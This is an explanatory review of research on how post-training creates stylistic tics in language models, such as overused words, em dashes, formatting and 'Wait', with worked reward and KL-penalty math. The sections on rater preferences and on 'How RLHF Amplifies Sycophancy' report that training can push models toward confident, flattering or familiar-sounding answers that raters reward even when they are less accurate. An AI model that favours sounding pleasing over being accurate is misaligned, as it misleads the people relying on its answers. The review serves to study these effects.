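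Freeburg measured the rates and the models' responses to instructions, but inferred both halves of the causal theory. Freeburg didn't vary the amount of markdown in any model's training data, and the developers differ in their pretraining data, SFT answers and much else besides RLHF. Freeburg acknowledges this and uses "RLHF" as shorthand for the whole process.

The one direct comparison of a base model with its post-trained version used Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, and the post-trained model wrote none in 9,241. This is some evidence that post-training can suppress em dashes, but support for the theory would require a case in which post-training multiplies them. The base model's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words was also far below the human average, which gives little support to the idea that the model had already learned a strong em dash habit from markdown.

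A deeper problem is that the theory fits almost any result, since RLHF could have amplified the habit in a model that uses many em dashes or suppressed it in one that uses none. Freeburg concedes this and suggests a better test. If the theory is right, a model pretrained on very little markdown should use few em dashes even before fine-tuning. One rival explanation, from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, is that models picked up the em dash from digitised nineteenth-century books.

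### "Not X but Y"

Boggia makes a similar argument about emphatic correction, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey." Web text contains plenty of advertising and motivational writing that uses it, so a base model could learn it there. Raters who like confident answers would then reward it. Boggia thinks the raters' preference is probably the decisive influence. A third, weaker influence is that a model writes from left to right and, unlike a person editing a draft, can't go back to delete a flourish.

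Each step is plausible, but Boggia compared people only with finished assistants, so the comparison can't show when the assistants picked up the habit. The case for RLHF extends a finding about single words such as "delve" to a whole construction, and Boggia calls it "inferential". Open models may not settle the question either. In *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of the Mandarin equivalent, ten of 12 open versions used the construction less often than people did, while the commercial models used it far more.

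### "Wait" in reasoning models

Researchers have traced one habit through training in much more detail. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, and many people took this as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the models to check their work. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted uses of "Wait" by 120 versions of open models solving math problems.

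They first looked at 18 cases in which developers or the researchers themselves had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the 18 cases the model still almost never wrote the word. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8 to 91.4 percent accuracy but wrote "wait" only four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already writes occasionally, which may be why it so rarely introduced the word.

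Training examples did introduce the word. Of 14 models that learned from written-out reasoning and started from a base model that didn't use the word, 13 used it afterwards. In Olmo 3, its rate rose even earlier, from 0.04 to 4.03 per thousand tokens during *mid-training*, a late phase of pretraining on selected data that included reasoning examples. So a base model isn't always a clean baseline, because its developers may already have trained it on the kind of text that assistants write.

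After that, the rate of "wait" depended on the details of the reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's developers released a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and its rate rose from about 5 to more than 12 per thousand tokens. Kou and colleagues' method, starting from the same base, lowered the rate slightly. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on 512 solutions full of "Wait", which brought its rate to 7.52. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the word didn't occur once in three million tokens.

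"Wait" is an imperfect stand-in for a tic, since it often has a purpose. When the researchers inserted an arithmetic error into a solution, the released Olmo 3 model wrote "wait" within two sentences 74 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent after correct steps. The training runs rewarded correct answers to math problems, so they can't show what happens when a reward model gives higher scores to certain phrases. They do show that one stage can introduce a habit and a later one can multiply or erase it, so two stages may be responsible for the same tic.

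### Preferences inside the SFT answers

Even if SFT introduces much of the style, that style may still reflect learned preferences, because newer SFT datasets include answers from assistants that had already been through post-training. Olmo 3's Instruct line was trained partly on GPT-4.1's answers, and its Think line, as Karouzos and colleagues note, on those of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For InstructGPT, it would have been reasonable to conclude that preferences had little to do with style introduced by SFT, because OpenAI's contractors wrote the example answers themselves.

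GPT-4.1 also has the highest em dash rate in Freeburg's table. A model trained to imitate enough of its answers could pick up the em dashes even if no rater or reward model favoured them during that model's own training. A comparison of stages would correctly show that the habit appeared during SFT, but if OpenAI's raters had rewarded it in GPT-4.1, the habit would still come from their preference. Preferences can also enter when a developer uses a reward model or an AI judge to choose which answers go into an SFT dataset, because the new model then imitates the chosen answers. Such borrowing may also partly explain why different companies' assistants sound alike.

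To separate imitation from inherited preference, someone would have to train copies of one base model on different sets of SFT answers, some sets written by people and others by preference-trained assistants, then give every copy the same preference training. Anand and colleagues also say that a stronger causal claim would require controlled training runs that vary one ingredient at a time from a fixed base model.

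## Do human raters prefer text that contains the tics?

The evidence that raters like the overused words themselves is weak. In the largest experiment, people chose the version of an abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time. Other results suggest that raters start to dislike a word once they associate it with AI. Raters more clearly favour long, confident and cheerful answers, sometimes even when those answers are less accurate.

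### Twenty-one words

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified the 50 words whose use in PubMed abstracts had increased most between 2020 and 2024, excluding words with an obvious reason to spread, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. The model used 21 of the 50 words, including "delves", "intricate", "underscores" and "showcasing", significantly more often than the original authors had.

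Juzek and Ward looked for several possible causes of ChatGPT's overuse of certain words. Copying from the training data was an unlikely cause, because ChatGPT's abstracts contained "delves" 183 times per million words, while collections of preprint abstracts, PubMed abstracts, news and Wikipedia text each contained it fewer than four times. The architecture was also an unlikely cause. They measured how predictable human and ChatGPT abstracts were for two versions of Llama 2 that share an architecture, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. The base version scored 1.62 on human abstracts and 1.63 on ChatGPT's. The chat version, which had been through fine-tuning and RLHF, scored 1.05 and 0.89.

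This points to post-training, but it can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of fine-tuning. It also concerns ChatGPT's prose as a whole, and the 21 words are only a small part of that. Juzek and Ward found no evidence for the other causes, but still suspect that training data and model design have some influence.

In a test of the role of raters, 201 people in India chose between two ChatGPT-written abstracts of the same paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. After exclusions, 607 ratings remained. Raters chose the version without the words slightly more often, but chance could easily explain the difference. In half of the 30 pairs, one version used "delve" in its first sentence, and raters rejected that version about 58 percent of the time. In the other half, they chose the version with the overused words about 52 percent of the time, which was also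 within the range of chance.

Juzek and Ward suspect that some raters already knew "delve" as a sign of AI. Clumsy writing may also have contributed, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to include the words whether or not they suited the paper. One abstract about blood pressure, for example, said that its findings "surpass previous knowledge".

### A preference of 2.4 points

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided that problem by using a model's own word choices. They first identified words that post-training promotes by giving the opening halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts to Llama 3.2 3B Base and to its post-trained version, Instruct, and comparing the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in Base to 51.4 in Instruct, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than Base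 did, and 813 of them were also more common in Instruct's continuations than in the abstracts' original second halves.

Juzek and Ward consider human feedback the most plausible cause of the increase, because they knew of no evidence that instruction tuning makes models overuse words. But Instruct was also trained with SFT, so some of the words it overuses may have come from the example answers used in that training.

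Next, they had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and had Instruct write 500 new abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. They discarded any that contained one of 21 well-known AI words, such as "delve". They scored each remaining abstract by weighting its words in proportion to their percentage increase in frequency from Base to Instruct. For 30 of the papers, raters saw a high-scoring abstract beside a low-scoring one of about the same length.

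AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants from countries there where English is widely used, 90 percent of them from Africa. In the 4,039 ratings left after exclusions, participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

The result is less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.01) suggests. That test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but its published test compares the preference with zero percent instead of 50, an even split. The figures from that test imply a standard error of about 1.6 points. The result is therefore only one and a half standard errors from an even split, and is compatible with a true preference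 anywhere between about 49 and 55.5 percent.

Raters' preference for high-scoring abstracts reversed when those abstracts contained "nuanced", the word that post-training had promoted most. They chose the high-scoring version 46.6 percent of the time in those pairs, compared with 54.5 percent in the others. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, and high-scoring abstracts averaged 7.2 in total, so these were the pairs where the scores differed most. Perhaps raters recognised the word, as they seem to have recognised "delve". But Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after they had the results, and the percentages imply that only about eight of the 30 pairs contained "nuanced".

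Even if the overall preference is real, the words may not have caused it. Instruct wrote the two abstracts in each pair separately, so the one with more of the overused words could also have had smoother syntax or bolder claims. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no such pattern, though they can't rule one out. A better test would use a *matched edit*, a pair of texts that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature, such as two copies of an abstract where one uses "nuanced" and the other "subtle". Because a post-trained model wrote both abstracts in each pair, Juzek and Ward's experiment also can't show whether raters prefer assistants' prose to people's.

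Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8 percent. Most of these had failed checks that placed an instruction to click a particular button in the middle of an abstract, and others had answered too fast to have read the text. The researchers cite similar rates in other online studies, and random clicking would only have diluted a real preference. However, commercial raters often work under time pressure, and someone who skims may rely on impressive words more than someone who reads. The exclusions may therefore have removed some of the participants most like the raters who produce real preference data.

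### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

A popular explanation for AI assistants' use of "delve" is that the word is common where the raters live. In April 2024 the investor Paul Graham posted that "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it, and many Nigerians objected that the word was ordinary in their formal English. Alex Hern then suggested in his *Guardian* column that Nigerian business English uses "delve" much more than British or American English, and that African workers had passed the habit on through the examples they supplied. He described the result as "an AI system that writes slightly like an African" (quoted in Ugwuanyi, 2026, *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*). In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, Willison extended the idea to the votes raters cast in RLHF and called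 it "a pretty solid theory".

The theory holds only if "delve" is unusually common in these workers' English, and counts of the word give conflicting results. Ugwuanyi looked up "delve into" in NOW, a large collection of online news. It was most common in several Asian varieties, such as Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, and Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top. In the International Corpus of English, Juzek and Ward found no variety that especially favoured their 21 words, although the corpus has only about a million words for most varieties. *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) found "delve" four times as often in Nigerian writing as in American writing, but the Nigerian figure is based on five occurrences in 400,782 words, and the two samples may contain different kinds of text. None of these studies counted the word separately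 in business English, the genre Hern named.

Chooi's Nigerian figure is also only about 12 uses per million words, while ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts, though a different genre, contained the four forms of the verb 218 times per million. Even if the word came from the workers' own English, something else would have had to make it more frequent.

Chooi also looked for traces of Nigerian English in the models. Remotasks, a platform the data company Scale AI used to hire annotators, blocked workers in Nigeria in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 before the block, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. Chooi compared how often each two-word sequence occurred in the models' answers and in samples of Nigerian and American English, measuring the difference on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

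| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.691 | 0.706 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.695 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.692 | 0.706 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.709 | 0.722 |

Post-training moved Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 away from both Nigerian and American English. Llama 2 moved slightly less from Nigerian English than from American English, while Llama 3.1 moved slightly more. The post-trained Llama 2 also tended to avoid contractions, as formal Nigerian English does. Chooi suggests that annotators can pass their style on to a model, but the differences are a few thousandths, and Meta may have changed much else in post-training between the two releases. It is also an inference that Meta used these workers.

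The counts for "delve" itself are tiny. In samples of similar size, the post-trained Llama 3.1 used the word 12 times and the post-trained Llama 2 used it seven times, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Llama 2 had the larger proportional increase over its base version, but the base Llama 2 had used the word only once and the base Llama 3.1 only twice. Chooi draws no firm conclusion.

The rater experiments don't support the theory either. Juzek and Ward's Indian raters disliked abstracts that began with "delve", and their mostly African raters never saw the word. The study also had no British or American group for comparison. Ugwuanyi sees prejudice in the attention given to "delve", which came only ninth on one list of words typical of ChatGPT. He quotes Nigerians who fear that teachers abroad will take their normal vocabulary as proof of cheating.

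### Raters in a hurry

Juzek and Ward also suggest an explanation that doesn't depend on dialect. Raters who skim an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, since spotting a word is quicker than checking a claim. They mention age as another possible factor, because raters tend to be young and almost all of the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT. Raters may also like text that feels familiar.

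Some raters certainly check very little. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, took 40 general questions and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer, which differed in length, factual errors and quality of English. The judges were 377 crowd workers in the United States and 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. Their choices produced Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which a higher number means more wins. These are five of the 12 versions:

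| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Grammatical errors, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Several major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |

The ratings predict that crowd workers would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one about 58 percent of the time, while experts would choose the short correct one about 69 percent of the time. The errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day as a remedy for stress. Crowd workers penalised bad grammar slightly more than they penalised such errors. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, the crowd still rated short answers with major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 versus 963).

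The crowd workers were American, so an African dialect can't explain their choices. But the experiment varied the answers' length and errors, not their vocabulary. Longer answers can also be better because they give more detail, and the experts preferred them too.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to testing style. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively or cautiously, and in complex or simple language. Crowd workers who were native English speakers then looked for errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers underestimated the rate of factual errors, more so for assertive answers and less so for cautious ones. Overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). These correlations don't prove that style raised the scores, because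 the better answers may also have sounded more confident.

The results are mixed for complex language, which is closer to words like "nuanced". Crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex answers, so complexity did not make the crowd miss errors as assertiveness did. However, crowd workers wrongly perceived both complex and assertive answers as less repetitive, which could help a tic go unnoticed. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than one of Cohere's Command models at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary because the models differed in origin as well as training.

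The hurried-rater explanation therefore has some support that the dialect explanation lacks, but none of these experiments varied both time pressure and overused words. Researchers could test both explanations by showing the same matched edits to raters in Lagos, Manila and London, giving some of them 20 seconds and others as long as they like.

### What Arena's voters reward

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, volunteers ask their own questions, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site ranks the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies reward models. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the group behind the site added the style of the answers to the formula:

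$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between their answers in one style feature, such as length, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The regression estimates all the β's and γ's together, so a model's estimated strength reflects only the wins that its style doesn't explain. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total before putting the features on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

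Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031, headers at 0.024 and bold type at 0.019. In an otherwise even match, one extra unit of length on the common scale would give an answer a 56 percent chance of winning, while one extra unit of lists would give it less than 51 percent. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from sixth place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from sixth to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to tenth.

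These coefficients don't prove that voters like length for its own sake. A long answer may win because it explains its reasoning, and the regression will then count some of that substance as style. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomised trials are needed to measure the effects properly.

Arena later extended its style correction to emojis and tone, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five categories of tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to make fun of them. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. The analysis is again observational, and it doesn't separate the effect of compliments such as "Great question!" from that of the rest of a cheerful answer.

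Arena has since published its ranking code and has logged changes to its method since July 2025, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models based on millions of users' preferences, according to its *Product Changelog*. Such reward models can learn voters' preference for length and cheerfulness unless a developer corrects for style.

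### Choosing once and reading every day

Arena's voters are AI users, so any gap between what raters reward and what users want can't depend only on who the raters are. Rating also differs from ordinary use. A rater compares two answers, while someone who uses an assistant at work may read hundreds of its answers in a week. A single comparison can't show that a pattern keeps recurring. A hundred raters could each prefer the answer with "nuanced" in it and still dislike a model that used the word in a hundred consecutive answers, but their votes wouldn't reflect that dislike.

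Juzek and Ward also ask whose taste in words a model should match. They point out that raters often work in the Global South, while most of the complaints about "delve" have come from the Global North. A model that suits the raters could irritate readers in the Global North, but their experiment didn't compare the two groups.

The results for "delve" and "nuanced" hint that exposure changes what people prefer. If so, raters will vote against a word only after it becomes notorious, and by then the model may have picked up another. Juzek and Ward's counts fit this pattern. "Delves" fell from 183 uses per million words in ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 in the newer GPT-4o mini, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Raters or an intervention by OpenAI may have caused these changes, or they may be an artefact of the method.

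A direct test would be to give people an assistant with or without a particular tic for several weeks, and ask them on the first day and again on the last which version they prefer. If they liked the tic at first but disliked it by the end, training on preference data from single comparisons would reward a habit those people come to find annoying.

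## How can a slight preference become a constant habit?

Training against a reward model doesn't reproduce raters' preferences in proportion. If raters choose the answer with a certain word 52 percent of the time, the trained model may use that word in most of its answers, or still in very few, depending on how common the word was at the start and how strong the KL penalty is. Juzek and Ward think overused words came from preferences too slight for anyone to notice until training amplified them. This is mathematically possible under RLHF, and researchers have produced a similar effect with bold type and bulleted lists.

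### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer y. With $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ again standing for the new policy and the starting model, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first term is the average reward, and the second is the KL penalty.

Now suppose that we add a tiny amount of probability to one answer and take it from another. As the derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows, extra probability on answer y changes the total at the rate

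$$r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \beta$$

If this rate were higher for one answer than for another, moving probability to the first would raise the total, and the policy would not yet be the best one. At the best policy, the rate is therefore the same for every answer. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

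where the constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts from its old probability and gains a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose that answers A and B are equally good, but A has a feature that earns it an extra reward δ. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything the two answers share:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\beta}\right)$$

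So training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(δ/β).

### From 52.4 percent to a habit

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 52.4 percent preference that Juzek and Ward measured for abstracts with more of the overused words corresponds to a reward advantage of

$$\delta = \ln\frac{0.524}{0.476} \approx 0.096$$

Suppose a feature with this advantage appears in 1 percent of the starting model's answers, so its odds are 1 to 99. The table shows how common the feature becomes under the best policy.

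| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 55% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99% |

The raters' odds were about 1.1 to 1, and the formula raises them to the power 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.02.

Researchers use values this small. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) set β to 0.1 for DPO and started it at 0.01 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with β = 0.02.

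The exponential also magnifies the uncertainty in that estimate, which ran from about 49 to 55.5 percent. At β = 0.02, the lower figure would shrink the feature's share from 1 percent to 0.14 percent, and the higher one would raise it to 99.8 percent. The 52.4 percent is for abstracts that differed in many words, so any single word probably had a smaller advantage. The example shows that a preference of this size could be enough to create a tic, but we can't use it to predict how often a particular model will write "underscore".

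### Where real training departs from the formula

The worked example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preference exactly, that responses with and without the feature are otherwise identical, and that training reaches the best policy.

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still get the size of the reward differences wrong. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. If a reward model doubles the advantage to 0.192, a policy trained at β = 0.1 will use the feature in 6.5 percent of answers instead of 2.6 percent. For the same reason, we can't tell from β alone which of two developers restrained its model more.

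A slight preference can also become a constant habit when a reward model labels the pairs for DPO. Raters who slightly favour a word will still reject it in 47.6 percent of otherwise equal pairs, and those rejections limit how much the model learns to use it. A reward model that always labels the higher-scoring answer as chosen will never reject the word in such pairs, however small its advantage, so the preference looks unanimous in the data used for DPO.

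Features seldom stand alone, either. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that allows for this. When optimization is weak, the change in a feature's share p is approximately

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)}{\beta}\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the two averages are the rewards of the starting model's answers with and without the feature. The gap between them includes the effects of everything that tends to accompany the feature, so a habit can spread although nobody likes it.

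Suppose that half of a model's answers are thorough and half are thin, and that the thorough ones get 0.3 more reward. Closing summaries add nothing to the reward, but they appear in 20 percent of the thorough answers and 5 percent of the thin ones. At β = 0.1, the exponential formula makes 95 percent of answers thorough, and closing summaries rise from 12.5 to 19 percent of all answers. They can't rise above 20 percent unless the reward model also scores the summary itself as a sign of thoroughness.

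The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero for a feature that rarely occurs, which fits the finding that reinforcement learning rarely taught models to write "Wait" if they didn't already. Likewise, Bhalla and colleagues say that preference training in general can hardly teach a trait that is too rare after SFT without damaging the model. A feature that SFT has already made common can increase more. The multiplier of 2.6 adds less than two percentage points to a share of 1 percent, but it raises a share of 20 percent to almost 40 percent.

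Shapira and colleagues show that when optimization is stronger, a few answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome, so a feature can spread even if answers containing it score worse on average.

Training may also miss the best policy. If it stops early, the habit will be weaker than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the habit could become stronger than predicted when β is small. A real model often can't represent the ideal distribution over many good answers, but it can easily learn to repeat one of them, so optimization tends toward a handful of outputs. This prediction is qualitative and applies to rewards that only separate valid from invalid outputs.

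Without a KL penalty, the formula sets no limit, and the outcome depends on the rewards and the length of training. Olmo 3's developers left the penalty out, yet Karouzos and colleagues found that versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. Most of these versions were trained with rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, which did little to favor any one style.

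### A preference for familiar text

A reward for one word doesn't explain why an assistant's answers to the same prompt resemble each other in so many ways. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) proposes a broader cause, which it calls *typicality bias*. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Raters may therefore favour conventional answers over unusual ones of equal quality.

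The paper measures how conventional an answer is by its log-probability under a base model, and writes the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt and makes no difference. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. Putting this reward into the exponential formula gives

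$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Among equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. Suppose a model has three equally good ways to open a story and uses them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them gives 78, 20 and 2 percent. If α is four times β, the power is 5, and the model uses the most common opening 97 percent of the time.

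Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 when they measured predictability with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with another base model, GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more predictable than the other in its pair got the higher helpfulness rating about 59 percent of the time.

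The 0.57 estimate of α can't go straight into the formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of about 200 tokens, the equivalent weight is 0.57/200, which gives a power of about 1.03 when β is 0.1. Without that conversion, the power would be 6.7, a drastic sharpening. The data support a preference for predictable answers, but they don't show that it is strong enough to cause the sameness users notice.

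They also don't show that familiarity itself attracted the raters. The answers in each pair had equal ratings for correctness, but the more predictable one may also have been clearer or longer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues checked four more preference datasets with five base models, and the preferred answer was the more predictable one in 54 to 62 percent of pairs. These checks didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 supplied the labels for one of the datasets, so that dataset isn't evidence about people's preferences.

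Two findings from earlier sections don't fit the typicality bias theory well. Post-training made Llama use "nuanced", a word the base model rarely used, about 80 times as often. A preference for text the base model finds likely should have made most rare words rarer, though "nuanced" could be an exception if it was already the most likely choice in certain sentences. Post-trained models also repeated shorter runs of existing text than base models did. Typicality bias better explains why answers resemble each other than why they share particular words.

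In a later test, *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from each training stage of two 7-billion-parameter families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories for ten prompts. They then used a base model from the other family to measure how surprising each story was per token.

| Writer | Change from base after SFT | Change from base after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
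| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

The stories did become more predictable, but almost all of the change came with SFT. Zephyr's DPO training left them about as predictable as before, even though it used UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues had found typicality bias. DPO made the stories more typical of each family's own finished model. In these families, preference training seems to have strengthened the models' own style more than it made the writing resemble common text.

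Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models from every training stage choose between pairs of stories. When they asked which story was better, no trained model's preference for the more predictable one was even one percentage point higher than its base model's. But they used only ten prompts, so they can't rule out an increase of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT can leave outputs too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the dataset. Developers want some narrowing, because training removes bad answers. Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers to separate this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers. That loss accounted for only 38 percent of the lost diversity on one coding benchmark, but 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

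A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, and it gave the same one every time, about a flat tire and a fork in the road. When they asked for several jokes with a probability for each, it gave five different ones. Across their creative-writing tests, this kind of prompt made the outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. The model could evidently still produce other jokes, but this doesn't show what caused the repetition.

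### A few hundred biased pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to make a reward model favor a format, either bold type or lists. They removed every pair containing the format from UltraFeedback, then added a small number of matched edits and always marked the version with the format as chosen. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new matched edits per format.

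| Share of biased pairs added | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

The biased pairs made up 0.7 percent of the dataset, or a few hundred out of tens of thousands. The researchers had removed all other examples with lists, so the reward model could learn about lists only from these pairs, where the list was the only possible reason for the label. Ordinary preference data contains both good and bad answers with lists, so the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

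These percentages also measure something different from Juzek and Ward's 52.4 percent. A rater's choice between the same two answers varies, but a reward model gives them the same scores each time. The 88 percent is the share of test pairs in which the bold version scored higher, perhaps by very little, so the Bradley–Terry formula can't convert it into δ.

The researchers next trained policies with these reward models. Starting from Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, they sampled five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts and used the best- and worst-scoring answers as a pair for DPO. All four policies ended up using more bold type and more lists than the starting model, which already used both heavily. This was true even of the policy whose reward model had seen no biased pairs. Removing a format from the preference data therefore didn't stop training from amplifying it. Adding extra bold pairs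 to the reward model's data made the policy use bold even more.

In a later experiment, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits of character and tone in the training data, including cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. For each trait, they rewrote the example answers for 5 percent of SFT prompts and made new preference pairs for 5 percent of DPO prompts. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on this data acquired all five traits, though how often it showed a trait depended on the prompts. Because they planted the traits at both stages, we can't tell from this experiment what the preference pairs would have done alone.

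### Repeated rounds

With a fixed starting model, the formula sets a ceiling. At β = 0.1, the feature from the worked example reaches 2.6 percent of answers, and further training on the same reward doesn't raise it. But some developers train in rounds, and each round measures the KL penalty from the model the previous round produced, not from the original. If the reward stays the same, the feature's share grows over five rounds from 1 percent to 2.6, 6.5, 15, 32 and then 55 percent, the same result as training once at β = 0.02.

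*From Lists to Emojis* compares two ways of applying DPO to a Llama model that used much less formatting. In one run, the researchers trained it on 60,000 prompts in a single round. In the other, they split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000. Before each of these rounds, the current model wrote new answers for the reward model to score, and the researchers reset the reference for the KL penalty.

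After one round, the model in the second run used bold type and lists about as much as the model that had trained on all 60,000 prompts at once. By the end, it used them much more. This fits the formula, in which a new reference raises the ceiling but more data doesn't. Fresh answers may also have contributed, since a model that already writes more lists gives the reward model more lists to choose from. The experiment changed the reference and the answers together, so it doesn't separate their effects. PPO, which also learns from its own new answers, produced more of both formats than the single DPO run. PPO's KL coefficient started ten times lower, though, so the weaker penalty may explain some of the difference.

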